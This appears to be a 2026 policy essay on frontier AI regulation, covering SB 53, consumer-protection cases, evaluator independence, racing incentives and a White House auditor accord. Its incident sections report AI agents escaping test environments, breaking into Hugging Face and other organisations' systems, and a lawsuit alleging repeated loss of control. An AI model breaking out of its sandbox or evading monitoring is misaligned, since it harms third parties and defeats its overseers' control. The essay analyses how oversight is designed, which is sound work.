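Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but it did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic says the framework describes how it assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of sabotage or loss of control. The framework also sorts models into tiers by ability and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

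Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company says the policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law. A sensible reason to keep such policies separate from the law is that a company may avoid setting ambitious goals if missing one could lead to a lawsuit.

Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy because the framework defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. The legally binding document therefore leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion, and the company's detailed promises remain voluntary. She expects that if even Anthropic responds to a law by committing to as little as it can, other companies will do the same.

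The compliance framework is broader in one respect, since the voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. But the main criticism is strong, and Anthropic's own announcement makes it more awkward. The company wrote that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, though it did so openly. The law did not prevent this because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

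The law might not have been much of an obstacle anyway. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have removed the promise by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and it published both at once.

Which document counts as the legal framework matters more when a company fails to follow a rule it hasn't repealed. If the voluntary policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the Attorney General could have asked whether the missing bioweapon filters in contractors' conversations violated it. If Gallagher is right about the compliance framework, the Attorney General would have much less basis for a case.

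SB 53 partly covers Anthropic's voluntary policy, because the law's ban on false statements applies to anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. Anthropic can break a voluntary promise without a fine under SB 53, but it can't claim to have kept the promise when it knows it didn't.

The public also learns more from the voluntary policy than from the law in some areas. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same kind of information as the summaries companies must send California every quarter. But Anthropic publishes its reports, while the state keeps the summaries confidential.

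A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has an obvious reason to write rules that are easy to comply with, and SB 53 sets few minimum standards to prevent this. But Anthropic's decision to end its pause promise doesn't establish that legal enforcement generally leads companies to promise less. Anthropic is only one company, and it blamed competition, not SB 53.

### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't have to be reported

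SB 53's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The reason is how the law defines a critical safety incident. A cyberattack by an AI generally counts only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without any such harm, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack came closest to this last category, but a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone.

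Snow's reading is therefore plausible, which means the threshold is too high for a law meant to give early warning. Regulators can learn from a near miss before anyone dies. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't solve the problem, because its law also defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or enormous damage.

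OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

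In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in its handling of safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. As far as the public record shows, nobody had paid a penalty under the law by early December.

### How consumer-protection law reaches false safety claims

A safety promise can have legal consequences even without an AI law, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. If a company falsely advertises that it tests every model for a certain danger, the FTC can challenge the advertisement as deceptive even if no law requires the testing.

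In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law.

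California has gone further. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in mid-November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accused the company of deceptive safety claims and of putting the public at risk.

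The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran risky tests in secure environments with constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

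No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but the case shows why the older laws may be more useful than SB 53 in some situations. Under them, Bonta doesn't have to prove that the attack caused $1 billion in damage, and he can ask a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. Penalties under the unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted each misled customer separately, 400 customers would match SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

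Consumer-protection law usually takes effect after the harm is done, and it is hard to prove that ordinary customers chose a chatbot because of a promise about bioweapons. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a regulator could disprove "we monitor every test" by finding one unmonitored test but would struggle to disprove "we use appropriate safeguards". Finding the evidence can also take a long time. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and heavily edited messages.

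### Federal access to models before release

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 executive order created a scheme in which companies can give the government access to their models before release. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also made testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

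On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered it to block foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable under export-control rules. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The episode showed that a government can stop a release within days. But the order did not enforce any promise in Anthropic's frameworks, so other companies can learn little from it about which safeguards would keep their models on sale.

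### Who should write the standards

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, says SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength. As Gallagher summarises his view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand it should lead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

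SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a fixed technical standard that will go out of date. As training methods improve, companies will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but its recommendations don't change the law by themselves. A required test for dangerous abilities would probably go out of date even sooner than the threshold.

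Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that companies shouldn't either, because they will tend towards the weakest rules. Outside audits can't fix this by themselves. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

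She points to financial accounting as an alternative. Auditors check American companies' accounts against rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent body of experts supervised by a federal regulator. Ball's argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of legislation, but it doesn't show that only AI companies can write them.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more competitive version called a regulatory market. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident, and license private regulators to develop the tests and rules for achieving them. Each AI company would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the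 licence of any that failed.

AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent this, but supervision works only if officials can measure the outcomes. Without an agreed measure of near-disasters in AI, a lenient regulator could look as good as a strict one until something went badly wrong. Officials could start with things they can measure, such as how often models escape from tests or how quickly companies notice.

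No such market exists for frontier AI, though some of Anthropic's recent proposals resemble parts of one. Anthropic has suggested that the government license evaluators. It also wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, but nobody has formally introduced it. The draft would go further than SB 53 by requiring assessment by an independent third party, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as rigorous as the strongest measures it has proposed. If the federal rules were weak, states could not enforce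 stronger ones for three years, and time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in that time at their recent pace.

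## The 2026 calls to slow down and the White House accord on auditors

An AI company that slows down to do more safety work may lose customers to rivals that don't. In 2026, employees, chief executives and finally the White House proposed ways around this problem. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors. But no two companies had publicly agreed to limit how fast they improve their models.

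### Why each company races

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explained the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), several years before releases reached their current pace. They wrote that responsible development includes testing a system before release and being willing to delay the release until there is good evidence that the system is safe, which takes time and money. If being first is valuable, a company that cuts its safety work gains an advantage, and its rivals then have a reason to cut theirs too.

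Economists call this a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Companies A and B share a market worth 12 units of profit, and if they move at the same speed, each earns 6. If only one races, it takes 3 units from the other. Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would leave the whole industry less trusted and under strict new rules. Each company that races therefore costs A and B 2 units each.

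| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| A races | A earns 7, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 7 by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing leaves A one unit better off in both cases, because A gains 3 units of market share and bears only 2 units of the extra risk. B has the same choice, so both race and earn 2 each when they could have earned 6 each by being careful. The table leaves out harm to the public. Because other people bear that harm, companies have a further reason to spend too little on safety.

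Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table:

- Companies share a large gain if all of them are careful (6 each).
- A careful company loses little if its rival races (here it loses a lot, falling from 6 to 1).
- A company gains little by racing against a careful rival (from 6 to 7).
- Companies share a large loss if all of them race (2 each).

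The fifth condition is trust. In this example trust isn't enough, because A does better by racing even if it is certain B will be careful. But the result depends on how much a company gains by being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage may be weak or absent. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If racing took only 1 unit from the rival, a company that raced would lose more than it gained, and both companies would choose to be careful.

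### How detection and a penalty change the choice

Suppose an inspector catches a racing company with probability *p*, and the company then pays a penalty *F*. The average penalty for racing is therefore *pF*. Racing was worth 1 extra unit, so being careful becomes the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1.

If the inspector catches half of all cases, any penalty above 2 units makes being careful the better choice. With a penalty of 4, a company that races against a careful rival earns 7 − 0.5 × 4 = 5 on average, compared with 6 for being careful. If both race, each earns 0 on average, and either could earn 1 by being careful instead. If the inspector catches only one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 units, which is more than either company ever earns in the table. Without a penalty, even perfect detection doesn't change the payoffs.

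Companies can also punish one another if the competition goes on for many rounds. Suppose each company is careful until it sees the other race, and then races in every round after that. A company that races first gains 1 unit in that round and loses 4 in every later round. It should stay careful if it values the next round's profit at least 20 per cent as much as this round's. If its rival takes two rounds to notice, the figure rises to about 45 per cent, so slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain.

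Fast progress weakens this kind of punishment too. Askell and colleagues note that if AI develops very quickly, the competition may be more like a single round, which gives companies less reason to cooperate. Drug companies also want to get to market first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make selling an unsafe drug expensive.

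Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026 to explain why it wasn't calling for one company to pause immediately. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that such a pause would change who leads the field without giving society the broader deliberation it needs. A credible slowdown would require several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Anthropic thought checking would be difficult because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

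### The employees' request and Amodei's three steps

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They were concerned that AI might soon automate AI research and that nobody would then be able to slow the whole field down, even if everyone wanted to.

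The signatories included senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines, a younger AI company. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This helps because a company that wants to slow down can now be more confident that people at its rivals want the same. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements themselves, before the government got involved.

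Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. His second was that he thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could have been catastrophic if the models had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was a personal judgement, and the essay's opening argument includes no calculation to support the timeline.

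Amodei rejected the 2023 calls for a pause because he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Today's models can do both, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
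2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not other companies did the same. In the two-company example, evaluators make detection more likely, but they don't impose a penalty. The second step would set the rule that evaluators could catch companies breaking. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

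Leaders of rival companies have supported the general idea of slowing down. In August, while OpenAI was holding back Astra, Sam Altman supported slower development across the industry. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

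Such endorsements are easy to make, and Musk's example shows why they are weak evidence of what a company will do. Both companies in the table race even though they would sincerely prefer the outcome in which each earns 6.

### What Anthropic has done since September

Anthropic has taken several steps that outsiders can check:

- On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test models and safeguards from inside the company.
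- By 15 October it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR.
- It was also using SecureBio as an evaluator by then, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.
- On 30 November it announced its pause on the general release of new advanced models.

On the same day as the pause, Amodei published an outline for legislation calling for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic's steps so far address evaluators better than speed, because the release pause doesn't stop the company from improving its models internally.

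EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team has company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. An outside tester who receives a finished model two weeks before launch can do none of this. If the evaluators find a problem during training, the company can still fix it without delaying a launch.

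News reports gave different impressions of how freely METR can publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could require METR to remove sensitive findings. Both are right. For its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could then disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

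METR used that right. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the removed material hard even to describe without giving it away. Anthropic therefore can't withhold evidence without readers knowing, which is much better than the usual arrangement, in which they don't know what is missing.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no power that the company can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

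METR's published work is some evidence against the first complaint. In February, Anthropic made an argument about automated research that METR found inadequate, and in November METR said that the August report understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's work. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have published either criticism. But the complaint about power is correct. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access and would suffer mainly bad publicity if it did.

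Accenture's independence raises different questions. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better and said it was paying because neither exists yet.

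A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if it received Anthropic's whole billion, the payments would be well under 1 per cent of its income. Accenture's reliance on Claude Code is harder to reconcile with the rule. Accenture also sells AI services to other businesses, and a harsh public report on Claude could embarrass its sales staff.

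OpenAI's embedded evaluators, announced in November, also include METR, so the same small organisation will now assess the two companies that compete most closely. This could make its judgements easier to compare, but it will stretch METR's staff, who took 30 to 83 days to review Anthropic's reports earlier in the year.

### Releases since September

The companies' release dates show little sign of a slowdown. The gap between Anthropic's Fable models fell from twelve weeks to ten after Amodei's September essay. Google released Gemini 4 Argon four weeks after its previous model, then released three stable versions of other Gemini 4 models within nine days in November. OpenAI added two more GPT-6 models in the four weeks after it released Astra.

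These dates are a crude test because the companies had probably been working on the autumn models since before September, and several of Google's are variants of one generation. A company could also slow its research and still release smaller models as often as before. METR's November estimate that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months is better evidence, although it also reflects work from before the essay.

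Anthropic's release pause is too recent to show up in its release dates. With another ten-week gap like the last one, the next Fable model would have been due around 18 January 2027, so outsiders can't distinguish the pause from the normal schedule until then.

### The accord of 29 September

Sixteen days before Anthropic announced METR's access, it and five other companies made a promise about outside auditors to President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers of the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, are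 not among the six.

The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
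3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording about technical systems followed a series of accidents. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident. The accord therefore covers dangers during testing and training, which many earlier promises about releases did not cover.

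The accord contains no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's four layers are about checking the work, and none limits how fast a company may develop its models.

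The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety team of its own staff |
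| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene its independent board committee, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The last promise is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet, so a company that doesn't hold the meeting can still claim that it tried.

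Even so, these promises are easier to check than most of the 2023 White House commitments, which had no deadlines. By New Year's Day, each company should be able to name its auditor to anyone who asks. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators who may satisfy the promise, so the other four companies probably have more to do before the deadline.

The schedule is still slow compared with the technology. The deadline for minimum standards is four months after the signing. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will slightly more than double in that period.

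### What the auditors can do

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, so a company could choose a lenient one or replace one that was too critical. Listed companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms have to follow common accounting rules and can lose their licence for bad work. AI auditors have no such rules yet. The minimum standards in the accord are internal, which means each company can write its own. They are due a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so an auditor who starts on 31 December may have nothing definite to audit against until the end of January.

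Stan points out that no one has set a date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet every deadline in the table before an auditor had examined any controls. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, also do not require anyone to publish the results. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the public may learn only that an audit took place. Nuclear inspectors in the United States also keep their findings confidential, but they share serious concerns with a regulator that can close the plant.

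The accord doesn't clearly give anyone the power to stop a release either. The board committee comes closest, because it must ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. But a company could release a model first and fix the problems later. The joint safety board at Microsoft and OpenAI had the same weakness when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The simplest remedy would be a rule that no frontier model goes on sale until the auditor has reported and the committee has replied.

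In the two-company example, the accord may raise the chance of detection, but it leaves the penalty close to zero. A company that falsely claimed to have met the accord's terms could still face a consumer-protection case.

### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

People often suspect that the leading companies want rules that will protect them from competition, which is known as regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of this. The suspicion is reasonable, since a start-up couldn't match a billion-dollar evaluation programme, and an agreement to slow down would preserve the leaders' positions. Competition also often benefits the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which companies would earn more by cooperating but customers would pay more. They reply that companies can agree to maintain a level of safety work and still compete on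 everything else.

That reply works better for safety standards than for limits on speed, because research speed is one of the main things AI companies compete on. The details of Amodei's proposals are also somewhat reassuring. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Applying the rules only to the largest developers would also spare most start-ups.

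Another objection is that China will overtake American companies if they slow down. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, an argument the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises and accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei wants the country to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety.

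This supports a short slowdown better than a long one. If America's lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, democratic countries can't gain that much time by themselves without giving up the lead. They would need export controls that widened the gap, or an agreement with China that both sides could verify. The American and Chinese governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which may help with trust but doesn't detect hidden training runs.

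Critics also ask why companies that think they are moving too fast don't slow down. The payoff table is the standard answer, but events in 2026 weaken it somewhat. OpenAI paused some of its work in August and Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models in November, both without waiting for an agreement with their rivals. A pause of a few weeks evidently hurts a company less than the table suggests, perhaps because customers don't switch that quickly. A pause of a year would hurt much more, and no leading company has tried one.

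Amodei argues that a careful company can also improve its rivals' behaviour by example. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. In the example, attracting recruits this way would be a reward for being careful, and any reward worth more than 1 unit would change both companies' choice.

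Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some recruits may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to develop more powerful AI faster, and that even the company's best safety practices are far from good enough. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example to some extent without being in the lead, which makes it harder to justify staying in front for the sake of safety.

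### A common body for standards

Most of the open questions about auditors would be easier to settle if one organisation set the rules for all auditors. As a start, the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the second step of Amodei's plan also calls for common standards. But neither plan has so far produced an organisation with its own staff and authority.

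Such a body could set standards for what embedded evaluators may see and how they should report it, which Anthropic acknowledges do not exist. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science of evaluation as well as about the evaluators' independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If two auditors test the same model and reach different conclusions, a company can choose the one it prefers.

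A standards body could also assign the auditors and pay them with fees collected from every leading company. That would provide the pooled funding Anthropic says it wants and prevent companies from hiring a friendlier auditor after a bad report.

The strength of the standards depends largely on who controls the body that sets them. If the companies write the standards themselves, they will be tempted to settle on rules that all of them already meet, as the oil industry did with its drilling standards. The accounting board that Gallagher suggests as a model avoids this by using independent experts under a federal regulator. A purely private body would also face problems under competition law if it tried to limit how fast its members develop AI, so it could probably set standards for audits well before it could limit the pace of development.
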